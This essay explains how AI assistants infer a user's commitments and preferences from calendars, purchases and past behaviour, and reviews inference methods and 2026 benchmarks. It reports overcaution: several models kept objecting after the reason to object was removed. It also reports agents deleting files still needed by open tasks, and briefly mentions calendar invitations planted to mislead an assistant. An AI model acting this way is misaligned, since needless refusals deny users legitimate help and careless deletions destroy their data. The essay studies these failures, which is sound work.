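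The kind of purchase record matters too. The card data Einav and colleagues used gave the merchant, date and amount, as an ordinary statement does, but not what the customer bought. An assistant that saw only Lena's card statement would know that she shops at a supermarket but nothing about gluten. It would need an itemised receipt or an online order, and even then the purchase might be a gift for a friend.

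A calendar entry may likewise commit someone other than the person who wrote it. For *The Calendar is Crucial* (2006), Neustaedter, Brush and Greenberg interviewed members of 44 middle-class families in Seattle and Calgary. In 17 of the families, one person did all the scheduling and told the others about events that concerned them. If Lena does this in her household, she may have typed "pickup" to keep track of her partner's turn. The entry would be accurate, but she would be free to take the 16:40. If her partner does the scheduling, an entry Lena has never seen may commit her to something.

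Neustaedter and colleagues also found that families abbreviate names and places and use colours for particular people. An assistant that reads only an entry's text would miss the colour, which in some homes is the only sign of whose turn it is. Outsiders can also send invitations, possibly to mislead an assistant, so an entry from an unknown sender deserves little weight until Lena has responded to it.

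### When records contradict each other

Records are harder to interpret when two of them are fairly convincing but can't both be right. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from such conflicts, with 541 cases about 40 invented people. The assistant sees short notes about the person and an ordinary request, and the notes don't settle which of them applies.

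In one case, Selene, a part-time bookkeeper with chronic kidney disease who is in a clinical trial, asks for help fitting her dialysis, trial visits and bookkeeping appointments into a manageable week. A research coordinator says she has had dialysis on Monday, Wednesday and Friday afternoons for six months, and her sister has seen her come home exhausted on those evenings. But Selene has said that Tuesday and Thursday mornings would leave her time to recover, and she books client meetings on Mondays and Wednesdays as though she had no treatment then.

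Assistants typically fail by combining conflicting records. An assistant might schedule dialysis on Tuesday and Thursday and also keep Monday, Wednesday and Friday evenings free for recovery. The resulting week looks consistent but matches neither schedule. Yang and colleagues want the assistant to point out the conflict and ask Selene or the clinic which days are right.

The rule of thumb works poorly here. Selene made the records that point to Tuesday and Thursday, while those that point to Monday, Wednesday and Friday come from the coordinator and Selene's sister. But the clinic runs the dialysis sessions, so the coordinator is better placed to know the schedule. The evidence also looks less balanced than the test's design implies, because Selene's remark about Tuesdays and Thursdays could easily describe a schedule she would like, while two people independently describe the one she seems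 to have. Monday, Wednesday and Friday are probably right, but a missed dialysis session could be dangerous, and one phone call to the clinic would settle the matter. In the meantime, the assistant could suggest bookkeeping from home on Tuesday and Thursday afternoons, which are free of dialysis under both schedules.

Yang and colleagues tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none of the strongest models now available. Two other models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, marked each answer out of 20. The best model averaged less than 15. On the 227 cases in which sources disagree, as in Selene's, the average score was 11.9 from one marker and 11.6 from the other. The models were fairly good at noticing conflicts and sticking to the facts in the notes, but all five scored lowest for asking about the missing information. They often described the disagreement and then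 gave advice that ignored it.

Fixed rules about which source to believe don't resolve these conflicts. In another case, two bank employees have told a shop owner that her account is a business account, but a printed summary from her accountant classifies it as personal. A majority vote would favor the employees, although neither has put anything in writing. Always trusting official records fails too. One mother gives her daughter ibuprofen because, as she recalls, a pediatrician advised it. A clinic record rules the drug out, but she suspects that the clinic has mixed up two patients' files. Pharmacy records of her repeated purchases of children's ibuprofen support her account of what she gives her daughter, but they are not evidence that the drug is safe for the child.

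Yang and colleagues' own method has the model choose a type of response, such as committing to an answer, asking, or recommending a check, before writing it. When sources conflicted, Claude Sonnet 5 chose to recommend a check in 74% of cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro still committed to an answer in 40%. The method made the confidence of both models' advice fit the evidence better, but Gemini's overall gain was small because its answers covered less of what mattered to the decision.

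An assistant may also never see the conflict, because many assistants rely on notes that a memory system has extracted from old conversations instead of rereading them. When Yang and colleagues tested four such systems on simulated conversations spanning 10 to 18 months, the best system preserved the whole conflict in 92% of cases and the worst in 46%. If the notes included Selene's Monday client meetings but not the coordinator's report, even a careful assistant would book over her dialysis.

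### Accurate records and current wants

The argument for relying on records depends on two premises, that records show people's arrangements accurately and that people still want what they arranged. These premises tend to fail for different records. A recorded card payment nearly always took place, so the first premise is safe for Lena's gym in a narrow sense, but it is very doubtful that she still wants what she arranged. The doubt about "pickup" is mostly about accuracy, because the entry could refer to a child, a parcel or her partner's turn.

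But if it does refer to a child Lena collects, the arrangement is probably still current. A school would ring her the first time nobody came, and she would soon correct the calendar or the arrangement. The gym has no reason to ring her about a missed visit. An assistant can therefore judge a record's reliability partly by asking who would have noticed if it had gone out of date. The Denver hotel already has its money, so possibly nobody would notice an outdated booking until Friday night.

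## What repeated patterns can and cannot establish

Suppose Lena had never typed "pickup". Her assistant might still notice that she never has meetings at 17:00 on Thursdays and suspect that something prevents them. A gap like this can point to a commitment she never wrote down, but it can also have many other causes.

### Inferring a constraint from a gap

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) presents a method for finding constraints that explain what people don't do. The method starts from a model of what someone could do and how rewarding each option would be. For example, a general model of cars might allow speeds of up to 500 km/h. If one driver never goes above 100 km/h, even though driving faster would save time, a speed limit would explain the difference.

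The method uses the Boltzmann formula, but forbidden actions drop out of the denominator:

P(behavior | constraint) = exp(r(behavior)) / Z(constraint)

β is already folded into the reward r, and the sum Z includes only the courses of action that the constraint still allows. Forbidding something the person never did makes Z smaller, which makes everything they did do more probable. Forbidding something they did do makes their behavior impossible. The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probable options without removing any that the person took.

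Suppose Lena's Thursday meetings start on the hour from 10:00 to 17:00, and each of these eight slots is equally likely unless something blocks it. None of her last 30 Thursday meetings was at 17:00. If that slot is open, each meeting had a 1 in 8 chance of landing where it did. If the slot is blocked, the chance was 1 in 7. Each meeting therefore favors "blocked" by a ratio of 8/7, and all 30 together favor it by

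(8/7)³⁰ ≈ 55

If one slot in 20 is blocked for a typical user, the prior odds are 1 to 19 and the posterior odds are 55 to 19, which is a probability of about 74% that the slot is blocked. After only ten meetings, the likelihood ratio would be 3.8 and the probability 17%. This calculation requires only the times of the meetings Lena had, unlike the earlier one about invitations to an untouched slot.

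This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the slots are equally popular. If only one meeting in 30 would be at 17:00 even without a constraint, because most people are packing up by then, the ratio after 30 meetings is just 2.8 and the probability is 13%. In a simulated grid, Scobee and Sastry's program similarly missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because hardly anyone heading for the goal would have moved that way even without the ban.

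Exceptions are a bigger problem. Scobee and Sastry's method requires that the person never broke the constraint, so if Lena took one 17:00 meeting while her sister did the pickup, the method would rule out any constraint on that slot. They suggest relaxing this requirement in future work. If the assistant assumes that one meeting in 50 lands in a blocked slot anyway, the probability that the slot is blocked is 61% with no exceptions in 30 meetings and 18% with one, which still gives the assistant some reason to keep looking.

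Lena may also avoid 16:00 meetings because they could overrun. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the method to actions with uncertain results, estimating both the constraints and how much risk the person tolerates.

### False constraints

An assistant wouldn't know in advance to check 17:00 on Thursdays, so it would probably search the whole week, which has 40 slots if every weekday is like Thursday. If one slot in 20 is blocked, about two of the 40 are. With ten meetings on each weekday, about ten of the other 38 slots will also be empty by chance, so only two of the 12 gaps are blocked slots, the same 17% as before. With 30 meetings on each weekday, chance leaves fewer than one open slot empty on average, and 74% of the gaps are blocked slots, also as before.

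The prior of one in 20 keeps the assistant from mistaking meaningless gaps for constraints. Without it, an assistant that treated every gap with a ratio above 3 as a constraint would block a quarter of Lena's open slots after ten meetings a day. It would do worse if it also searched by person, place and topic, since each of these adds more meaningless gaps.

If the search can consider any possible constraint, the best-fitting one always forbids everything the person hasn't yet done. If Lena had never been to Chicago, an assistant using that constraint would refuse to book the flight. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by considering only simple constraints, such as a ban on one location or one kind of move. Their program adds these one at a time, starting with the one that explains the most, and stops when the next would barely improve the fit.

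Someone still has to choose the threshold for adding constraints. When the threshold was very low and the program had fewer than ten examples, its predictions matched the examples closely, but many of the constraints it inferred were false. Scobee and Sastry also tested the method on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The program correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle of the room, but it also marked three empty squares as forbidden.

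### Why more data may not settle the matter

More meetings make it less likely that an empty hour is an accident, but they don't show why the hour is empty. Scobee and Sastry's method assumes the person's rewards are known. If Lena hates late meetings and the model of her rewards leaves this out, the program will report her dislike as a constraint. At least five explanations fit an hour that is always empty, and which one is right matters for the 16:40 flight, because she would be in the air at 17:00.

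| Explanation | Lena's case | What the assistant should do about the 16:40 flight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constraint | She collects a child | Avoid it, or ask her first |
| Dislike | She hates late meetings | Book it, since a flight isn't a meeting |
| False belief | She thinks the meeting rooms close at 17:00 | Book it, and tell her that they stay open |
| Procrastination | She keeps the hour for the gym and never goes | Probably book it |
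| Colleagues' schedules | Her team goes home at 16:30 on Thursdays | Book it |

Suppose each of these explanations has a prior probability of 5%, which leaves 75% for chance, and that any of the five would keep the slot completely empty. Thirty meetings multiply the odds of each explanation against chance by the same factor of 55, which raises each explanation to 19% and lowers chance to 5%. After 300 meetings, the probability of chance is practically zero, but each explanation is still at only 20%. The assistant can then be almost certain that the gap has a cause, but it has no more evidence for one of the five than for another.

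A mild dislike would be easier to rule out, because Lena would then occasionally accept a 17:00 meeting. Explanations that predict exactly the same behavior are the hardest to tell apart. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares how economists and machine-learning researchers infer what people want from a series of choices, and describes this ambiguity as a basic challenge for both fields.

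The ambiguity often does little harm if the assistant only has to predict that a pattern will continue. Rawat and Rust give the example of Google Maps, where researchers fitted a model of route preferences to 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16% to 24%. Similarly, an assistant that suggests meeting times can avoid 17:00 on Thursdays without knowing why Lena does, but it needs the reason when something new comes up, such as a flight.

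### False beliefs and temptation

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a program that infers people's preferences while allowing for their mistakes. In one example, a simulated person walking through a small town to get lunch heads for a vegetarian café but eats at a donut shop she passes on the way. She may prefer donuts, but then she could have gone to a closer branch of the same shop. Perhaps she didn't know the closer branch was open, or she wanted the café and gave in to temptation.

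The program models temptation with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value steeply over a short initial delay and more gradually after that. Someone who discounts this way might take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When the 30th day comes, they want the $100 instead. A "sophisticated" person foresees such reversals and may take a longer route to avoid a donut shop, while a "naive" person doesn't foresee them.

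In another test, a person ate lunch at the donut shop twice and at the café once, taking a long route to the café that avoided the shop. A program that treats every mistake as random noise would infer that she prefers donuts. Evans and colleagues' program gave a 59% probability that she prefers the café, because the detour looks like an effort to resist temptation.

Of the 50 people who saw the same three lunches, 54% also thought that she preferred the café. This supports the idea that people don't just count choices, but such an even split is only weak support for the program's answer. There was also no real person whose preference could show which answer was right. Evans and colleagues want future work to find a better standard than human guesses.

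Lena's gym membership raises the same problem. The main example in Skalse and Abate (2024), *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, is someone who buys a gym membership and never uses it. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16 and the benefits have a reward of 30, with each step coming one period after the last. This person divides a reward by 2 if it is one period away and by 3 if it is two. On the day she joins, the whole plan seems worthwhile because its value is −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once she has joined, the value of exercising is −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she doesn't exercise.

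Skalse and Abate prove that even unlimited observations of someone who weighs the future inconsistently leave her wants ambiguous. Different reward functions would produce the same behavior but imply different choices if she weighed the future consistently. Lena's unused membership therefore can't show whether she would be better off exercising. An assistant can predict fairly safely that she won't go this week, but it shouldn't conclude that she doesn't want to.

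Delays are just as hard to interpret. *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019) considers people who have to finish a task by a deadline and who foresee their own tendency to put things off. If the chance of finishing never falls from one period to the next, and the observer knows nothing about how the task's costs and benefits vary, the pattern is consistent with any degree of procrastination, including none. Lena may book flights at the last minute because she puts off dull jobs, or because she waits until her plans are firm.

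### Why simplicity isn't enough

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this doesn't work for inferring what people want. They divide an explanation of someone's behavior into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and includes the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions and has to infer both parts.

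Without assumptions about the planner, any reward function at all fits any behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three explanations that fit perfectly and are absurd:

- Lena wants nothing, and her planner simply makes her act as she does.
- Lena wants only to do exactly what she does at each moment, and always succeeds.
- Lena wants to avoid doing what she does, and always picks the worst option by that standard.

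All three are short to state once someone has described her behavior, so a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule them out. It also doesn't rule out the reverse of a sensible explanation. Suppose the sensible explanation is that Lena wants to collect her child and plans reasonably well. The reverse is that she wants to leave the child waiting but consistently plans against that goal, so she arrives at school on time every Thursday. Both explanations predict the same behavior, and the second is only slightly longer because it simply reverses her goal and the way she plans for it.

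Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to describe every human bias in detail. This part of their argument is a conjecture and is less convincing. Human behavior is so intricate that even its shortest description may have to include the person's real wants and biases. But even if the sensible explanation were the simplest, its reverse would be almost as simple, so simplicity would give an assistant very little reason to prefer either.

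### What narrows the field

Nobody seriously believes that Lena is trying to abandon her child. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. They hope that a few such assumptions, combined with enough data, will let us infer the rest.

An assistant can dismiss all the absurd explanations by assuming only that people rarely choose the option they like least and that parents usually want to collect their children. That would still leave the five ordinary explanations in the table. To choose between those, the assistant needs a different kind of evidence rather than more instances of the same pattern.

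Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player who calls a bet. She may want to win the money, and judge from the cards that she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win, and judge from his confident manner that he has the better hand. The call fits both explanations. An observer could learn more by watching her play when she knows her opponent's cards, because then the two motives would lead to different choices.

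Lena's equivalent is an invitation she would decline only if she had to. Suppose her chief executive asks to meet at 17:00 on Thursday, and she declines. If the chance of her declining is 90% under a real constraint and averages 15% under the other four explanations, her refusal favors the constraint by 6 to 1. This raises the constraint's probability from 20% to 60%, which 300 ordinary meetings could not do.

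The assistant could do even better by asking Lena a short question, since she knows why she keeps the hour free. Her answer would help even if the right explanation isn't on the assistant's list.

### Which events give way

What a user gives up to keep a commitment also shows how firm it is. Suppose Lena moved a dentist's appointment to make room for a client, and later moved a client to keep Thursday at 17:00 free. The assistant can infer that whatever happens at 17:00 usually comes before clients, and that clients usually come before the dentist. With enough such conflicts, it could estimate how good an option must be before she would want to reopen a plan. The filter override depends on this estimate.

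But people also move events because they are easy to move. Lena may often postpone lunch with her sister because her sister doesn't mind, not because the lunch matters less than a budget meeting. An assistant that looked only at what moved would conclude that her most understanding friends and relatives matter least to her. It should also check whether she found a new time. If she always reschedules the lunch within the week, she is probably committed to having it but flexible about when.

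In 1994, Tom Mitchell and colleagues described Calendar Apprentice, which learned rules from a user's past meetings and used them to suggest the time, place and length of new ones. In 2002, Eric Horvitz and colleagues presented Coordinate, which combined calendars with records of computer use to forecast when someone would be available and whether they were likely to attend a meeting. Both systems looked for regularities in what people did, but neither had to work out how a person would settle a new conflict between several events.

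*PEARL* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests that directly with a benchmark called CalConflictBench, which simulates a year in the calendars of ten invented users, such as a chief executive or the head of a research lab. Each user has hidden priorities that depend on their role, such as putting deadlines or staff first. In each of 104 rounds per user, the assistant receives a set of overlapping events and must accept exactly one. It also receives the outcomes of earlier conflicts, so it could learn the user's priorities.

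With five rival events in each round, GPT-5 chose wrongly 35% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 38% of the time. Both did much better than random guessing, which would be wrong 80% of the time. But they barely improved over the year. GPT-5's error rate fell by about 9% between the first and last quarters, and Gemini's fell by about as much. With error rates like these, Lena would still have to correct her assistant on about one in three conflicts in December.

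This may be partly because the models saw at most the last 20 rounds, so they could lose track of what they had learned in the spring. But a longer history alone doesn't seem to be enough. When Li and colleagues varied the number of past rounds that a smaller model saw from one to 20, its ability to improve hardly changed. Adding a memory to a standard prompting method didn't help either, and the resulting assistant made more mistakes towards the end of the year than at the start.

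Li and colleagues' own system, PEARL, keeps a short list of the user's apparent priorities in plain language and revises it as new conflicts arise. They trained a small model to use the list, rewarding it for choosing the right event and for ranking that event highly. Early in the year they also rewarded it for consulting or updating the list, then gradually shifted that reward towards ranking.

| Version of the small model | Error rate over the year | Fall in errors, first to last quarter |
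| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 45% | None |
| Untrained, with the list | 41% | 5% |
| Trained on correct answers | 27% | 33% |
| PEARL | 12% | 76% |

The list helps little unless the model has learned how to use it. After training, a model this small made about a third as many mistakes as GPT-5, so the task can clearly be learned. But the same generator produced the training and test calendars, so PEARL may have learned what kinds of priorities the generator gives people, which would be less useful for someone like Lena. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that real decisions depend on things calendars don't show, such as tiredness or tension between coworkers.

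The error rates of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are a poor guide to what a current assistant would do, because both models are from 2025 and much stronger ones have come out since. The benchmark also requires a choice every time, so an assistant gets no credit for asking the user instead.

### Learning from a few examples

*Inferring the Unspoken*, a study of household robots by Xu, Yang and colleagues, tests somewhat newer models on a similar problem. Each model saw three examples of a simulated person's behavior, then received a vague instruction in a new room, such as "prepare an apple", and had to work out which of the person's habits applied. Some habits were rules about where things go, such as keeping perishable food in the fridge, and others were about the order of tasks.

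GPT-5.5 named the right preference 85% of the time after seeing written logs of the three examples, and 50% of the time without them. The examples helped more with task orders than with placement rules. Without them, the model got 82% of the placement rules right, because most people keep perishable food in the fridge, but only 19% of the task orders, since common sense is little help in predicting whether a particular person tidies up before or after eating. With the three examples, it got 92% of the placement rules and 78% of the task orders right.

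An assistant can likewise guess without any records that Lena doesn't want a meeting at 03:00. Her history is most useful for habits peculiar to her, like the empty hour on Thursdays, but those are also the cases where the assistant is least able to use common sense to catch a mistaken inference.

To find where the errors arose, Xu and colleagues counted how many steps of each plan would have to change to match the correct one. For placement rules, GPT-5.5's plans were about 6 steps off when it planned directly from the examples, 2.4 when it first put the preference into words, and only 0.14 when the researchers told it the preference. Most of the error on these rules therefore came from working out what the person wanted rather than acting on it. Task orders were harder. Even when GPT-5.5 knew the preference, its plans were nearly 10 steps off in tasks that averaged about 36 steps.

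These results probably overstate how well an assistant would do with Lena's records. Xu and colleagues chose relevant examples for the model, while her assistant would have to find the relevant Thursdays among years of entries. Models that watched video instead of reading logs also did considerably worse, although calendars and bookings are more like logs.

The benefit of putting a preference into words should carry over, and Lena can also read the sentence and correct it. But the pattern supports only the wording "Lena has no meetings at 17:00 on Thursdays". If the assistant instead stores "Lena is unavailable at 17:00 on Thursdays", it has chosen one of the five explanations and may later reject a flight that she could have taken.

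## Finding the commitment that a request would break

An assistant can have the relevant record and never look at it. Lena's request mentions a cheap fare, Chicago and Thursday. A search of her files for these terms will find old boarding passes, airline newsletters and perhaps a restaurant a friend recommended, but it can miss the "pickup" entry, because that word has nothing to do with Chicago or flying. The earlier examples started with the entry and explained how to interpret it. In practice, the assistant starts with the request and has to find the entry among thousands of others.

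The search is harder still when no single record conflicts with the request. *PACE* (Kim, Jang and Kim, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks to be registered for a certification exam at 19:00. The user's workshop ends at 18:10, they have to collect their identification documents from a hotel by 18:30, and the exam centre is 45 minutes away. If they didn't need the documents, they could go straight from the workshop and arrive at 18:55. If the exam centre were next to the hotel, they would have half an hour to spare after collecting the documents. The plan fails only when all three facts hold, because leaving the hotel at 18:30 means arriving at 19:15.

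Whether there is a conflict also depends on how long it takes to reach the hotel, which the example leaves out. If the hotel is next door to the workshop, the user could be on the road by 18:15 and arrive exactly on time.

Lena's plan to catch her 19:30 flight could fail in the same way. Suppose she leaves the child with her sister at 17:30, the drive from there to the airport takes 75 minutes, and the airline stops accepting bags at 18:40. A check for overlapping calendar events would find nothing wrong, but she would reach the bag drop five minutes late.

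### The PACE test

Kim and colleagues built a set of 3,249 requests from 185 invented people. Each person has about 2,035 short facts, and on average four of them determine whether a given request makes sense. About half the requests conflict with the facts. Some conflicts concern time, like the exam. Others concern people, such as a request for a seafood restaurant when the friend who is coming has a shellfish allergy. Still others concern circumstances, such as a request for a quiet café when the user's usual one has live music that afternoon. The other facts include many distractors, which share a request's topic but don't affect the decision.

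An answer passes if it reaches the right decision for the right reason. Kim and colleagues gave the model only the decisive facts in some runs, everything in others, and facts chosen by a search program in the rest. Keyword search returns facts that share words with the request. Semantic search turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and returns the facts whose numbers are closest to those of the request. PACEMAKER is the researchers' own search method.

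| What the model saw | GPT-5.4-mini, conflict | GPT-5.4-mini, no conflict | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, conflict | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, no conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the decisive facts | 77% | 98% | 93% | 90% |
| Everything | 56% | 91% | 72% | 74% |
| Keyword search results | 40% | 91% | 57% | 78% |
| Semantic search results | 34% | 92% | 50% | 78% |
| PACEMAKER results | 59% | 92% | 76% | 79% |

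The facts that make a request unwise seldom resemble the request, so semantic search often misses them. On conflicting requests, GPT-5.4-mini did much worse with semantic search than when it read everything. The top ten results contained an average of 21% of the decisive facts, and they contained all of them for only 3% of requests.

Finding the decisive facts is only part of the problem. On conflicting requests, GPT-5.4-mini fell 44 points short of a perfect score when it read everything and 23 points short when it saw only the decisive facts. For Flash-Lite, the gap shrank from 28 points to 7. Some of the remaining failures may be reasonable disagreements. Kim and colleagues showed people a sample of the conflicting requests with their decisive facts, and the majority view matched the official label 88% of the time. The exceptions seem to have come mostly from people taking a more lenient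 view.

GPT-5.4-mini passed at least 91% of the non-conflicting requests, whichever records it was given. A model that misses conflicts can still score well on these requests, because it usually agrees when it finds no problem, and here agreeing is correct. Given all the records, GPT-5.4-mini made the wrong decision on 35% of conflicting requests and 4% of the others, so its main weakness is missing conflicts rather than refusing needlessly. Flash-Lite made the wrong decision on about 18% of each kind.

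But conflicts are probably much rarer in everyday life than in the test. If 50 of Lena's next 1,000 requests conflicted with a commitment, an assistant with GPT-5.4-mini's error rates would miss about 18 of those conflicts and object to about 36 harmless requests. Lena could overrule a false alarm in seconds, but she couldn't fix a missed pickup that quickly.

### Searching for reasons not to act

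An ordinary search looks for material related to the request. PACEMAKER looks for evidence against it, in four stages. For Lena's flight, they might work like this:

1. **Planning.** A language model lists up to three ways in which the request could go wrong, such as an existing commitment on Thursday afternoon, and writes search queries about them.
2. **Searching.** The program runs these queries and the original request through both keyword and semantic search. It gives slightly more weight to results from the queries about possible problems, and a model picks the ten most useful facts.
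3. **Following links.** The program has already linked every fact to the facts most similar to it. It now moves from the ten facts to their neighbours, then to the neighbours of those, for up to five steps. The "pickup" entry might lead to an email about when the school closes, which resembles the entry but not the flight request.
4. **Selecting.** A model reads everything found so far and keeps the ten facts that matter most to the decision.

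Another call to the model then produces the answer. With GPT-5.4-mini, PACEMAKER's ten final facts included 44% of the decisive ones on average, about twice as many as semantic search found. They included every decisive fact for only 13% of requests, but in some cases a few of the facts are enough to reveal the conflict. Removing the link-following stage reduced the pass rate on conflicting requests the most, from 59% to 52%. Removing planning reduced it to 54%, and removing the final selection made almost no difference.

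PACEMAKER's gain over reading everything was small for GPT-5.4-mini, from 56% to 59%, but much larger for the weakest model, a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen, from 31% to 53%. Kim and colleagues tested only these two models and Flash-Lite, all of them small. A leading model might read 2,035 short facts so reliably that PACEMAKER would add nothing. Real people have far more records than that, though, so an assistant will probably need some way to search them. Requests involving time had the lowest pass rates with all three models, which is a concern for travel booking.

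### Having the facts but not using them

Brown, Bari and colleagues (2026) found in *P-ContextBench* that models struggle even when they are given the complete records. They wrote messages and calendars for 100 invented people and hid personal facts in them. For example, the records might mention a trip to the pharmacy and a copay, but never name the disease. Some requests conflicted with a hidden constraint, as when a patient who feels fine asks whether to skip "the little pill" for a couple of days. On these requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 64% and GPT-5.4-mini 46%. Sonnet earned full marks in all three attempts on only 5% of these requests.

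Brown and colleagues then increased the irrelevant material from 1 word per relevant word to 2.5, which lowered scores on the harder tasks by less than a point. In PACE, by contrast, irrelevant facts lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score on conflicting requests by 21 points. Scale may explain the difference. Brown and colleagues made the logs 1.75 times as long, while a person's full set of facts in PACE is about 500 times as large as the set needed to decide a request.

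A model may even represent a constraint internally without using it. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of two open models to detect whether a hidden constraint applied, and it was 94% accurate for one model and 88% for the other. They then copied the activity from a run in which the prompt stated the constraint into a run in which the model had to infer it. This pushed one model strongly towards the right answer and had almost no effect on the other. A classifier can detect information that a model never uses, so its accuracy alone doesn't show that the model understood the constraint.

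The opposite error was more common. Seven of the 14 models tested, including Claude Opus 4.6, still tended to give the cautious answer after the researchers removed the reason for it. Prompts that told models to list preconditions or break down the goal before answering made this worse. On average, these prompts raised accuracy by about 4 points when a constraint applied and lowered it by about 40 points when none did. If Lena's assistant had a standing instruction to look for hidden conflicts before every booking, it might object to flights she could easily take.

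*AgentAbstain* (2026) recommends distinguishing failures to recognise a constraint from failures to respect one that the model has recognised, because they may need different training. Better search could help only with failures to recognise a constraint.

### Exploring a whole workspace

The models in PACE received their facts as tidy sentences, but an assistant on a real device has to decide which apps to open. In one scenario from Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's Implicit Intelligence test, a user asks an assistant to delete old interview recordings to free up space. Four of the six recordings are past the 90-day limit, but two of those four belong to unfinished tasks in the Reminders app. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Pro went by date alone and deleted all four. Gemini 3 Flash, which did much worse overall, checked the reminders and deleted only the two that were safe to remove. Sirdeshmukh and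 Wetter found that agents often failed by acting on what they could see at the start without exploring further. The agents could not ask the user questions, so they could only discover such conflicts by exploring.

The original study tested only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed, so its best score, 48.3%, isn't an estimate of how many everyday requests the model would handle correctly. Suppose the leading models all handle the same 950 of 1,000 everyday requests perfectly. Only the other 50 could enter the test. A model that solved half of those would score 50% on the test but get 97.5% of everyday requests right.

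The test's leaderboard, with a last stated update in March 2026, covers 20 models, half of them at two levels of reasoning effort. Claude Opus 4.6 leads with 53.2%. Its successor, Opus 4.7, scored 45.9%, but the margins of error are almost seven points either way, so the drop may be due to chance. More reasoning effort raised some models' scores slightly and lowered others'. The leaderboard has no results for the strongest models now available, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

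Success falls as the relevant records spread over more apps. In MYPCBENCH, the simulated desktop with 17 web apps, Jang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 fully completed 55.4% of 184 tasks, including 66% of those that involved one app and 36% of those that involved seven or more. Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to make mistakes unrelated to search. But never opening a required app was one of the two most common failures across all models, along with stopping too early.

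*Claw-Anything* (2026) gives the assistant more to read. A typical task includes ten services and about 192,000 words of records and activity logs. GPT-5.5 completed 34.5% of the tasks on a single attempt and 20% in all three attempts. Scores fell as the activity history grew longer and as the simulation added more irrelevant events. But when the researchers removed the history, success on tasks that depended on it fell from 21% to zero. Most commonly, agents failed by finding the relevant information and then not carrying out the right action. For example, an agent might read about Lena's pickup and still buy a ticket for the 16:40. Related tests, such as *iPrefBench* (2026), cover assistants that operate a phone.

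Some of what an assistant needs may be in earlier conversations. *π-Bench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulates five professionals who each work with an assistant over 20 sessions. Their requests leave out 524 requirements in total. The main score is the share of these that the assistant either meets or asks about before the user has to bring them up. GPT-5.4 did best, with 67%. Removing related earlier sessions lowered this share by an average of 9.5 points for the three models tested. The quality of the finished work fell by only 2.5 points, because the simulated user eventually supplied whatever was missing. Lena's correction might come too late, though, if the assistant buys a non-refundable ticket straight away.

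An assistant also has to decide how much to search for each request. *AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that decides this before it looks anything up. A user who asks "where is Lin Wei?" may also want to know whether she is free to talk. The assistant estimates the gap between the literal question and the likely need on a scale from 0 to 1, and uses the estimate to set a limit of between zero and five lookups. On 100 questions with an unstated need, it scored 0.07 higher for covering that need than an assistant that skipped the estimate. On plain factual questions, it made 82% fewer lookups than an assistant that checked every source, but was 70% accurate, compared with 77% for the other assistant.

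These results come from a simulated town with five residents, and the size of the estimated gap was a poor predictor of how much the lookups would help. Another problem is that "Book me the cheapest flight to Chicago on Thursday" sounds complete, so an assistant that judges the gap from the wording may hardly search at all. It might do better to limit the search according to how much harm a mistake would do, and search much longer before buying a ticket than before answering a question about the weather.

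### What invented users leave out

All of these tests use invented people, mainly because real records are private and real users are expensive to study. Kim and colleagues kept a request only if its decisive facts settled it clearly. Brown and colleagues threw out groups of messages and calendar entries if a second model couldn't work out the hidden fact from them. The calendar entry "Pickup" would probably have failed both checks, because even a careful reader can't tell whether it refers to a child or a parcel. Real calendars are full of such entries, so the tests may make the job look easier than it is.

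The tests also always include the decisive evidence somewhere in the records. In real use it may be missing, for example if Lena's sister agreed over lunch to collect the child this week and nobody wrote it down. An assistant could therefore do very well on PACE without learning to recognise that the records might be incomplete.

Language models wrote most of the invented lives. *PersonaCite* (2026) summarises research showing that simulated people can understate the differences within social groups and fail to capture unpredictable behavior. In PACE, GPT-5.4-mini wrote the facts, answered the requests and graded the answers. People agreed with its grades 93.5% of the time, so the grading is probably sound, but this doesn't show that the lives are realistic. The user in MYPCBENCH is Michael Scott from the sitcom *The Office*, whom the models probably know from their training data. They may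 therefore guess some of his habits without reading his records, which they couldn't do for Lena.

Some researchers have used more realistic material. Jang and colleagues based their tasks on requests discussed in an online community for users of OpenClaw, a personal agent, although the records behind the tasks are invented. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) draws on anonymized activity from real users. But records of real activity don't include the correct answers. A log could show that Lena took the 16:40 flight on a day with a "pickup" entry, but not whether someone else collected the child or Lena forgot.

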